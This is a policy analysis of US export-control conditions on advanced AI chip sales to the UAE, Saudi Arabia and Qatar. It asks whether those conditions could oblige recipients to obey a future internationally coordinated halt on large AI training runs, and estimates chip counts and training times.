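# Security conditions in Gulf AI chip deals and whether they could bind recipients to a future training halt

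## What do US export controls on AI chips do, and what would a coordinated training halt be?

The United States restricts exports of the processors that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which determine which goods need permission to leave the country or change hands abroad. Washington has nonetheless agreed to let the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and, since November 2026, Qatar buy advanced AI chips in large numbers. The Qatari agreement alone covers chips worth tens of billions of dollars, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), where SI stands for "super intelligence". In return, the buyers make promises about security, reporting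 and who may use the chips.

Some researchers and company heads want AI development to slow down, and several groups have proposed that governments agree to temporarily stop the largest training runs. The question here is whether the terms on which American chips reach the Gulf could also oblige buyers to stop training if governments made such an agreement. No source so far shows that any Gulf deal includes this obligation, so an answer has to draw on existing rules, proposals, and reasoning about whether the rules could be used to implement the proposals.

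### Chips, training and FLOP

An advanced AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or newer GB300, is a processor powerful enough to fall under the US controls on advanced computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) measures that power as total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the main threshold at a TPP of 4,800. It also covered chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they pack a lot of performance into a small area, because a buyer could otherwise match a controlled chip by combining several smaller ones. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that 12 million TPP equals the maximum power of about 750 H100s, which puts one H100 at about 16,000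 TPP, more than three times the threshold.

AI chips are used both to train models and to run them. A model like the one behind a chatbot consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. In training, the chips pass huge quantities of text or other data through the model, measure its errors and adjust the weights, over and over. Running the model, or inference, means using the finished weights to answer a question or carry out a task. Nvidia's data-centre chips can do both, so a buyer who orders them to serve customers also acquires the means to train. Wesley Holliday, a philosophy professor at Berkeley, explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that designers could restrict certain operations that training requires, producing a chip that runs existing models efficiently but is impractical for training new ones.

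Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control the export of weights for models trained with 10^26 operations or more, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. BIS has since withdrawn that rule. An H100, with a TPP of about 16,000, can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, a single H100 would take some 3,200 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, and 100,000 of them would take less than twelve days. Real clusters run well below their peak rate, so 100,000 chips would actually take weeks or months.

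Each chip in such a run handles a share of the data or of the model, and the chips must combine their adjustments before the next step begins, which takes very fast connections. Developers have therefore put their chips in one building or in a few sites with strong links between them. A November 2026 BIS rule covers the second arrangement by counting several data centres as one if they share resources or balance workloads, as the law firm Katten explains in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The need to keep chips close together may weaken. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that progress in distributed training could let developers join small clusters together for a large run.

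### How an export licence works

An export licence is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a particular transaction. The exporter, such as Nvidia or AMD for AI chips, applies by describing the goods, their intended use and the parties involved. BIS's *Part 750*, the licensing part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), sets out the procedure. BIS officials examine the item, its end use, the reliability of each party and any intelligence they have. They may request a check on the recipient before deciding, and they also take into account whether the host government prevents that check. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can review any application. A reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial, and if it doesn't respond, BIS assumes it has no objection. Disputes can go through three interagency bodies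 and ultimately to the President. The regulations allow 90 days for the whole process, though several events pause the count.

A licence condition is a requirement that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes into a single licence. Unless a condition limits it, a licence covers the items, end uses and parties in the application, according to a standard sentence that BIS prints on every licence and reproduces in its *Deemed Exports FAQs*. So if an exporter's application describes a data centre that will train AI models, and BIS approves the sale without a condition limiting training, the licence permits the training.

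The exporter is responsible for meeting the licence conditions, except any that BIS assigns to another party, such as the company that will own the chips. The exporter must send that party its condition in writing and, if the licence requires it, get a written acknowledgement. Applicants have some room to negotiate conditions, since BIS may pause the 90-day clock while they consider proposed terms or seek the agreement of the foreign parties. Once goods of the same kind qualify for a licence exception or no longer need a licence, the conditions no longer bind the exporter or any foreign recipient who agreed to them. BIS may also revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice.

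A January 2026 rule on AI chip sales to China and Macau shows what form such conditions can take, though it is not evidence of what the Gulf licences contain. The rule, published in the US Federal Register, limits shipments of a product to those destinations to half the volume that goes to US customers. It also requires recipients to screen their customers so that no barred party gains remote access. *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, adds that if a recipient rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that weights trained on the chips will not go to users the licence does not disclose. This last condition restricts who can receive trained weights but does not limit how much training the recipient does.

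An assurance is a promise by a foreign company or government about how it will protect and use what it receives. The EAR provide for one formal kind, from governments. When BIS would otherwise reject an application, it can ask the Secretary of State to obtain a promise of suitable end use from the other government, and BIS issues the licence within five days of receiving it. Companies also give assurances, in the application or in a separate agreement. The legal force of assurances varies. Under *Part 750*, a false statement in an application voids the licence from the date of issue, but this provision applies less clearly to a promise that the buyer made sincerely and later broke. That gives BIS a reason to make the promises it cares about most into licence conditions.

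### Why sales to the Gulf needed a licence from October 2023

BIS introduced its controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 and aimed them at China and Macau. A year later it extended the licence requirement, effective 17 November 2023, to countries in EAR groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (US arms embargoes), except those also in the favoured groups A:5 or A:6. JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* noted at the time that the UAE was in D:4 and in neither favoured group. The requirement also applied to Saudi Arabia.

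The list was based on missile concerns, but officials used it mainly because they were worried about China. In the 2023 rule, BIS described military uses of advanced AI, from automatic target recognition to battlefield decision-making, and said it wanted to make diversion harder through third countries, "particularly those with AI commercial and research ties to the PRC". Chips could be resold to China, but Chinese firms could also use them abroad. BIS cited credible public reporting that these firms had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and had used data centres outside China that contained such chips. A Chinese developer could train its model in a third country and bring the weights home.

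The requirement made exports subject to review but did not ban them. Officials were to presume approval for countries without an arms embargo, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or an embargoed country, including China. In practice, the Gulf applications moved slowly. Shilov's *U.S. delays Nvidia, AMD AI GPU export licenses to Middle East* (May 2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that applications from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Cerebras had been delayed or left unanswered during a national security review. He listed concerns about resale to China, Chinese firms training language models through the cloud, and military development. He thought the data centres were unlikely to resell the chips, since that would contradict their business, and was more concerned about remote access.

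The 2023 rule required licences for the movement of chips but left a gap for companies that rent out computing power, on which BIS only invited comments about further rules. BIS closed much of this gap in November 2026 with a control on data centres that serve Chinese firms. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes this as an extension from the shipment of chips to the remote provision of computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also moved the UAE from Country Group D:4 to A:5 in July. Since November, advanced AI chips for the UAE have needed a licence except in dealings that involve only approved entities, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

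### What a coordinated training halt would consist of

A coordinated training halt is an agreement among several governments to stop AI training runs above a stated size, for a set time or until a condition is met. None exists, and the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus. To be clear enough to follow, an agreement would have to specify who joins, which runs it covers, how long it lasts and who checks compliance.

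A coordinated halt would differ from the pauses that companies have announced because governments would take part. On 1 December 2026, Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September. Each company chose its own pause and could end it, and neither pause bound a competitor. OpenAI said its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Governments have so far only signed declarations. In November 2026, six governments, including Bahrain's, and ten AI companies signed a "Paris call for AI safety and security". According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the signatories promise disclosure, common standards and monitoring, and the companies also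 promise some independent testing and the shutdown of systems that go wrong. The signatories do not pledge to stop training, and neither the United States nor China has signed.

Proposals normally define the size of the runs in FLOP, but their thresholds differ widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, and the four that give a number would ban runs starting anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At peak rate, 1,000 H100s would complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days but would need more than thirty years for 10^27. A ban starting at 10^24 FLOP would therefore affect a great many modest data centres, while one starting at 10^27 would affect only the very largest. Consumer hardware also puts a practical floor on how few chips inspectors could control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that 100 high-end gaming processors match 33 H100s, so inspectors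 who wanted to control the use of a few dozen AI chips would have to make sure that nobody was quietly collecting gaming processors.

Proposed training halts range from months to a decade. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including Holliday, proposed a halt of perhaps ten years, during which manufacturers would produce only chips that cannot usefully train AI models. Ending production would not prevent training on chips already in data centres, so a halt would also need an obligation restricting their use.

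Somebody must then verify compliance. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, an international authority monitors training runs that are too small to be banned but above a lower threshold, and member states also monitor one another with satellites and other remote sensing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rejects shutting down every AI chip, which would be simpler to verify, because AI systems may be producing a great deal of economic value or supporting critical services. Under the kind of halt it describes, data centres would keep running existing models but stop large training runs, and inspectors would have to tell the two apart.

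### Why the countries that host data centres matter

A developer who has to stop a training run in one country can continue it in another that has enough suitable chips, because the data, code and partly trained weights are files that can be copied. The 2023 rule contains evidence that restrictions push computing across borders, since BIS described Chinese firms using data centres abroad to reach chips they could not buy at home. A halt among the countries where the leading developers are based would encourage similar moves if a country outside the halt had enough chips. Distributed training makes this easier, because a developer might spread one run over several hosts, each with too few chips to attract attention.

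Few countries could host a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which needs tens of thousands of chips and the electricity to power them. The Gulf states are joining them by buying chips. How much this matters for a halt depends on who controls the chips once they arrive. If an American company operates a data centre in Abu Dhabi, American law can reach it through the company, but it has much less reach over one that a state-owned Gulf firm runs for its own models.

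A halt clause would be a provision in a chip deal that obliges the recipient, the company or agency holding the chips, to obey a coordinated training halt that governments declare later. Its purpose would differ from that of the conditions that grew out of the 2023 rule, which aim to keep the chips, and the computing power they supply, away from China. A Gulf company could fulfil the rule's purpose by guarding its chips, refusing every Chinese customer and accounting to Washington for each processor, and still train a model using 10^27 FLOP for its own government. A halt would require the company to give up that training run.

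## How much computing power is going to the Gulf, and who will run it?

Reports put the number of chips going to the Gulf anywhere from a few thousand to more than a million, mostly because they count different things. Some count chips the US government has approved for export. Others count chips a company plans to buy, chips that have arrived, or chips already running in a data centre. The approvals are the best documented, while governments and companies have disclosed very little about deliveries. A training halt would have to cover all of these, since chips that are only approved or planned when governments declare the halt could be running a year later.

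### Approvals so far

Microsoft was one of the few companies to obtain licences to ship AI chips to the UAE under the Biden administration. Microsoft says those licences allowed it to build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s there, using a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, including GB300s. A GB300 is roughly eight times as fast as an A100 at 16-bit arithmetic, so the 60,400 may amount to only about 7,500 GB300s, depending on how Microsoft calculates the equivalence.

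By then the US and UAE governments had agreed on a much larger programme. During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, they unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt (GW) data centre campus, according to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The chip numbers came from anonymous sources. Two of them told Reuters, in a report carried by Malay Mail (2025), that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, at least through 2027 and possibly until 2030. A fifth would go to G42, a state-backed Emirati AI company, and the rest to US companies with data centres in the country. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), a Bloomberg report, gave the same annual figure and split but said the deal was still being negotiated and could change. The 500,000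 is best read as a ceiling that negotiators were discussing in May 2025.

BIS has since approved much smaller quantities. It licensed several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips under the framework, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*. These licences may include Microsoft's from September 2025. On 19 November 2025 the US Department of Commerce authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s each, subject to security and reporting requirements, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. For G42 this is about a third of the 100,000 chips a year in the reported draft. Talal Al Kaissi, who dealt with the Commerce Department for G42, told Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) that the campus would need many more.

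On 10 July 2026, a rule exempted approved entities, including G42, from the licence requirement, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), so licence totals are now a poor guide to what the UAE can buy. Saudi Arabia has no such exemption, so Humain is still limited to 35,000 unless Commerce raises the figure.

The Qatari deal of 23 November 2026 is the largest with an official chip count. The U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, including up to 100,000 for QAI, Qatar's national AI company. This is a commitment to approve exports over two years, so it is less definite than the authorisations for G42 and Humain. Commerce didn't name a chip model. In the Wall Street Journal, Wilkins compares the 300,000 with the 35,000 each for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but the comparison is rough because a chip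 delivered in 2028 may be much faster than a GB300.

### Stargate UAE and the strikes of March 2026

The UAE received its first delivery under the new approvals, a batch of Nvidia chips, in May 2026, according to its ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba. He did not say how many chips had arrived but expected more deliveries in the coming months (Ata, *UAE receives first batch of advanced American AI chips*).

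These chips are meant for the Abu Dhabi campus, whose first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. At full load it would use almost three times as much electricity as all the UAE's data centres do today, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The partners plan to open the first 200 megawatts (MW) in 2026. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives 500 MW for that year, but the partners' launch announcement and most later reporting give 200 MW. In El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?*, an executive at a state AI company said that work had never stopped, and the newspaper described the 200 MW as almost finished. In late October, The National still found it unclear how far the work had progressed.

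It is also unclear how many chips the first 200 MW will hold. A Reuters report carried by Gulf Today, *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025), put the likely number at 100,000. Humain's plans allow a rough check, since it expects to run about 6,000 chips of the same generation on 14 MW, or about 2.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 200 MW would power about 86,000 chips, and the 35,000 that G42 was approved to buy in November 2025 would need only about 80 MW. If G42 bought no more than that, more than half of the opening capacity would go unused unless other companies imported chips to fill it.

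The war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began in February 2026, has changed the plans for the rest of the campus. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Six months later the company said it could not restore data that was stored in only one of its UAE zones, according to EnterpriseAM. In April the Iranian armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target. The UAE is now likely to replace the single campus with a network of sites across the country, some perhaps underground or inside mountains, according to Reuters' sources in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, published in The Straits Times. They expect the first phase to go ahead at its original site, with extra protection against air attack. G42 said only that work was progressing as planned.

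A dispersed campus would be less suitable for one very large training run than the original design, but inspectors verifying a halt would have more sites to visit, and some might be under a mountain.

### Humain's plans in Saudi Arabia

Humain, which is owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, has announced plans far larger than its orders. On the day of the 35,000-chip approval, it said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips for data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United States, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia*. It now aims for 1.7 GW of capacity in 2027 and 3 GW by 2030.

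The expansion that Humain agreed with Nvidia in October 2026 covers at most 84 MW, about a twentieth of the 2027 target. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) breaks the expansion down into about 6,000 B300s from the last quarter of 2026 and about 21,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips from the middle of 2027. The total of about 27,000 is below the 35,000 that Commerce approved, but the approval counts in GB300 equivalents. The B300 is closely related to the GB300, so the 6,000 B300s would use up about 6,000 of the approved number. If each Vera Rubin chip counts for more than about 1.4 GB300s, the plan would exceed the approval and Humain would need further permission.

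Humain is also developing a campus at Oxagon, part of the Neom development, with the infrastructure company DataVolt, which will own and operate the site. The first 100 MW are under construction. Nebius, which rents out AI computing power, has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to half of that capacity, starting in the last quarter of 2027. Humain has said it intends to sign customers before it builds, so much of its announced capacity depends on finding them.

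### Who will operate the chips

A data centre's operator controls the machines from day to day and can stop a job. The operator doesn't have to own the chips, and the customers who rent them may be other companies. At Stargate UAE, for example, G42 builds the data centre while OpenAI and Oracle operate it, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). If the US government wanted training there to stop, it could approach the two American operators without asking G42 for anything.

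Washington has pushed for this arrangement. Under the reported UAE draft, 400,000 of the 500,000 chips a year would go to sites managed by American firms, a model some US officials favour because they worry about Gulf states' ties to China, according to Middle East Eye's *Microsoft receives licence to export thousands of AI chips to UAE*. The Qatari deal gives American firms a smaller share, with up to 200,000 chips for their data centres and up to 100,000 for QAI. Commerce describes the 200,000 as going to data centres "operated by U.S. companies", whereas Wilkins writes that American companies own the data centres. Commerce is a party to the deal, so its wording is the safer guide. For a halt, the operator matters more than the owner, because an American firm could switch off a training run even in a building owned by a Qatari fund.

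Three companies that Gulf states own or back, G42, Humain and QAI, together have approvals or commitments for up to 170,000 chips. American companies will have access to some of them. G42's 35,000 are for the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, which OpenAI and Oracle operate, though Semafor reports that G42 will use them to serve its own customers, from large cloud companies to users in energy and health care. It isn't clear who would decide whether those chips train a model. In Humain's 84 MW plan, an unnamed US client will take 50 MW of the Vera Rubin capacity. If the chips are spread evenly over that capacity, about 15,000 of the 27,000 would serve the American client, leaving about 12,000 for Humain's other customers or its own use.

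QAI's 100,000 chips are the largest block that Washington has agreed to let a Gulf company acquire without announcing an American operator. Other local firms are buying chips too. Aleria, an Abu Dhabi company, is deploying 16,000 Nvidia chips, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026). The expansion includes a new data centre in the United States, so some of the chips may not go to the Gulf.

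A halt clause would be most useful for chips like QAI's if no American company operates them, because the chip deal would then be one of the few ways to require a halt. An American operator would be only a partial safeguard, because the host government controls the territory and the power supply and could take over a site. But the government would have to do so openly, against a company with a legal duty to refuse.

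### Could one approved shipment support a run that a halt would forbid?

The time that a training run takes depends on its size and on the speed of the chips:

training time = FLOP of the run / (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved)

Commerce approved 35,000 GB300s for G42 and the same number for Humain. Nvidia rates a GB300 at about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, roughly two and a half times the speed of an H100. Chips in a cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. If the cluster achieves 40 per cent of its peak speed, each chip contributes 10^15 useful FLOP per second, and 35,000 of them contribute 3.5 × 10^19. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 33 days, and a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about five and a half months.

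The table applies the same assumptions to two other sets of chips. It counts both Humain's B300s and QAI's chips as equal to GB300s, which probably understates the computing power QAI will have by 2028. Two columns use 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, the lowest and highest thresholds among the proposed bans that *How to Catch a GPU* compares.

| Chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
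|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 (Humain's B300 order) | 2 days | 193 days | 2.6 years | 5.3 years |
| 35,000 (G42's or Humain's approval) | 8 hours | 33 days | 165 days | 331 days |
| 100,000 (QAI's share of the Qatari deal) | 3 hours | 12 days | 58 days | 116 days |

So one approved shipment could support a run that most versions of a halt would forbid. Even if a GB300 were no faster than an H100, 35,000 of them would still finish 10^26 FLOP in 83 days, though 5 × 10^26 would take almost fourteen months. It is less certain that all the chips would work on a single run. G42 and Humain both plan to sell computing power to customers. To train at this scale, they would have to take nearly all of it back for a month or more, and the chips would have to be housed close together.

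The length of the halt matters as much as the threshold. During a six-month halt, a company with 35,000 GB300s could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP with about two weeks to spare, but could not reach 10^27. During the ten-year halt that researchers proposed in October 2026, even the 6,000 B300s in Humain's order would have time for a run of 10^27 FLOP, if the chips lasted long enough. A clause that covered only the largest Gulf clusters might be enough for a short halt, but a long halt would require a clause that also covered much smaller recipients.

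## What have Gulf companies and governments promised in return for chips?

Gulf companies and governments have promised to guard American chips, check who uses them and keep Chinese firms away from them. None of the publicly described promises would oblige a recipient to stop training if governments agreed on a halt. But the record has large gaps because the parties have published only summaries of most deals. Much of the evidence comes from press releases, interviews with executives and reports based on anonymous sources.

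Promises with almost the same wording can have very different consequences if broken. If a recipient breaks a contract, the other company can claim damages. If an exporter breaks a licence condition, the US government can punish it. If a government ignores a joint statement, the usual consequence is a diplomatic complaint.

### The agreement between Microsoft and G42

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. The companies also signed what they call an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, although they are its only parties. They drafted it in close consultation with the US and UAE governments, and each company has to give security assurances to its own government, according to a May 2024 Reuters report published by Free Malaysia Today, *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI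 tech abroad*. At that time the two governments had no direct agreement on transfers of sensitive technology, so the security terms had to be set in a contract between companies.

Microsoft and G42 have not published the full text of their agreement. At the announcement, Microsoft called it binding and said that both companies would comply with US and international laws on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. In its 2025 account, Microsoft said that both must meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and customer checks. Regulators call these checks Know Your Customer (KYC), and they require a supplier to establish who a customer is before serving them. Microsoft executives told Reuters that G42 would use the checks to determine who was using Microsoft's technology and would not let Chinese firms train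 AI models with that technology.

Smith also described a possible second phase, in which Microsoft would export model weights and other sensitive technology. Encryption could not yet protect weights while a model was running, so Microsoft was considering alternatives, including a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of a data centre with restricted entry. The Commerce Department would have to approve any such exports, and Smith gave no firm timeline.

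The duties on responsible AI come closest to governing how G42 trains its models. According to Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024), G42 was adopting Microsoft's policies, which include safety and cybersecurity plans for training and deployment, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. These policies affect how a company prepares and protects a training run, but Microsoft has not mentioned any limit on the run's size.

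If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London. Arbitrators are private judges whom the parties agree to use, and most countries have joined a 1958 convention that requires their courts to enforce arbitrators' rulings from other countries. Microsoft told Reuters that it could therefore bypass the UAE's legal system and seize G42's assets in many countries.

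That is a real sanction, but it depends on Microsoft wanting to use it. The two governments are not parties to the contract, so they would normally have no claim of their own. Microsoft owns part of G42 and relies on it as a business partner, so a heavy penalty would hurt Microsoft too. The two companies could also agree to change the contract, unless it gives the governments an unreported veto.

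Microsoft executives said the deal requires G42 to comply with US regulations as they evolve, a duty that could still matter for a halt. If Washington implemented a halt through a regulation that covered G42's chips, G42 would owe compliance to Microsoft as well as to the US government, and Microsoft could seek penalties in London. This is an inference from one sentence in a news report, and the actual clause may cover only export rules or only Microsoft's technology. The clause would also be useless if Washington joined a halt without issuing a regulation, for example through a voluntary pact with American companies.

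### G42's promises about China

G42 made separate promises to reduce its ties to China. Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* reports that the House China Select Committee had found "extensive ties" between G42 and Chinese firms involved in surveillance and military research. G42 said it would remove hardware from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, and it sold its investments in Chinese companies. It also told US lawmakers it would stop buying Chinese equipment, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. Humain has publicly vowed not to buy from Huawei.

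G42's sale of its Chinese investments shows how a company can keep a promise without changing very much. A fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, took them over, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Axios. He also chairs G42, and his private investment firm is its parent, so he had influence over the investments both before and after the sale. A promise to stop training would have a similar weakness if it bound only G42, because G42 could transfer its chips or a partly trained model to a sister company. A halt clause would therefore have to cover affiliates and later holders of the chips.

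### Michael McCaul's objection

The Microsoft–G42 agreement worried some members of Congress, partly because two private companies had negotiated the safeguards behind closed doors. Michael McCaul, then the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told Reuters in May 2024 that Congress "still has not received a comprehensive briefing from the executive branch about this agreement". He also doubted that the safeguards would protect American technology from Chinese espionage.

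Microsoft answered that it welcomed a debate on a new legal framework for transfers of AI technology, and that G42 had to follow US regulations as they changed. In 2025 it added that it had consulted members and staff of both parties in both houses of Congress and adapted the agreement to their suggestions. This doesn't fully answer McCaul, who had complained about the executive branch. A company's conversations with selected members cannot replace a government briefing on what officials have accepted.

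Smith's description of the government's role supports part of the complaint. He told Reuters that the provisions for approval by Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, were "informal", though he said it would be clear whether she approved of something. A Commerce spokesperson said export controls would govern any transfers. The formal check was therefore the export licence, and the agreement gave officials a reason to grant it.

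### What the export licences require

In December 2024 Axios reported conditions from a licence for a Microsoft-operated site in the UAE. One of its sources said the US government had approved the licence that September. Microsoft had to keep out personnel from countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5) and anyone on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties subject to special restrictions. The ban also covered people physically in China, the Chinese government and personnel of any organisation headquartered in China. The same source said it covered people under Treasury sanctions too.

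Two of the sources said the licence also prohibits using the site and its chips to train models for people from D:5 countries. This condition is the most relevant to a halt because, by these accounts, Washington has already used a chip licence to prohibit a kind of training. To comply, Microsoft has to know which customers are training models and for whom.

But the condition works very differently from a halt clause. It depends on who the customer is, so an Emirati company could train a model of any size at the site without breaching it. It also applied from the day of the licence, whereas a halt clause would take effect only when governments declared a halt. And it binds Microsoft, an American company that operates the site. A similar condition on a Gulf company that operates its own chips would need more outside checking.

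Microsoft says its September 2025 licences are based on "updated and stringent technology safeguards". Smith mentioned work to "meet cybersecurity and physical security" requirements in Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025), and elsewhere described the conditions as very strict. Neither he nor the Commerce Department has published the conditions, so it is unclear whether they still include the 2024 training restriction.

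The approvals for G42 and Humain in November 2025 depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The US Department of Commerce said BIS was discussing the requirements with the companies, which suggests that some details were still open when it announced the approvals. People familiar with the matter refused to describe the specific conditions to Bloomberg. The reports could cover where each chip is or what the chips compute, and only the second would help inspectors verify a halt.

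The U.S. Department of Commerce wrote in a November 2026 release that the Qatari deal, "like prior deals with other countries in the region", contains security requirements that cover physical access, remote access and KYC. If that comparison is accurate, G42 and Humain have duties in all three areas. Remote access matters most for a halt, since most customers of a data centre never enter it. A recipient that controls and records remote access can cut off a customer who is training a prohibited model.

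Even the binding conditions lapse when the goods no longer need a licence. G42's may have lapsed in July 2026, when BIS exempted approved entities in the UAE, as Arnold & Porter's *Moving Up the Country Ladder* (2026) explains. Humain's conditions are more secure because it still needs a licence.

### G42's own compliance programme

G42's compliance programme for American technology goes beyond what any published rule requires. Under a policy it adopted in 2024, G42 and its affiliates do no business with anyone on the Consolidated Screening List, which combines several US government lists of restricted parties. G42 and Microsoft also have a joint compliance committee that meets every quarter, and teams from the two companies review progress every week.

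G42 runs what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment for the chips. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) describes it as a set of physical and cybersecurity protocols for approved Emirati organisations that acquire regulated US technology, with regular audits, third-party validation and oversight by both governments. According to a State Department release quoted in The National (2026), both sides regarded the environment as a "gold-standard framework" and the US side acknowledged that it was already operational. Neither government has published an audit, so outsiders have to rely on the judgement of two governments that want the partnership to succeed.

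G42 is also piloting a monitoring system called the Common Operating Picture. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says the system uses cryptography to track every workload and every token (a small unit of text that a language model processes), so that US partners could check in real time that only authorised users have access to the clusters. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that the State Department described G42 and its US partners as still "exploring" the system in spring 2026, so it may be far from complete.

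Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, praised the system and called it a "voluntary framework", so G42 can presumably change it or withdraw without breaking a law. Doing so would put continued Emirati access to American chips at risk, because the State Department has tied that access to "demonstrable security compliance". The system was designed to show who is using a cluster, but inspectors checking a halt would have to know what the cluster is computing. A log of every workload could help if it distinguished training from inference and G42 agreed to share it for that purpose.

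### What the governments have promised

The US and UAE governments began to make promises to each other after the Microsoft deal. Sheikh Tahnoon and President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, issued a joint statement on AI, which the UAE Embassy reproduces in *HH Tahnoon bin Zayed and Jake Sullivan*. The statement said the two presidents had told officials to develop a memorandum of understanding between the governments.

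The Trump administration and the UAE announced a broader framework, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, in May 2025. According to the US Department of Commerce's summary, the UAE would take stringent measures to prevent diversion, and both countries would strengthen know-your-customer (KYC) checks on access to the computing power. Only US hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud services, and approved cloud providers may use that power. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) raised the question of who could access the chips and what they could do with them. The Commerce summary covers access but not permitted uses.

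The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) lists two more commitments. The UAE will invest in, build or finance US data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It will also "further align" its national security regulations with those of the United States. If Washington treated a training halt as a national security rule, it could argue that the UAE should adopt a matching one. But the commitment has no deadline and names no regulation, and the UAE could reasonably answer that it had agreed only to prevent the diversion of technology.

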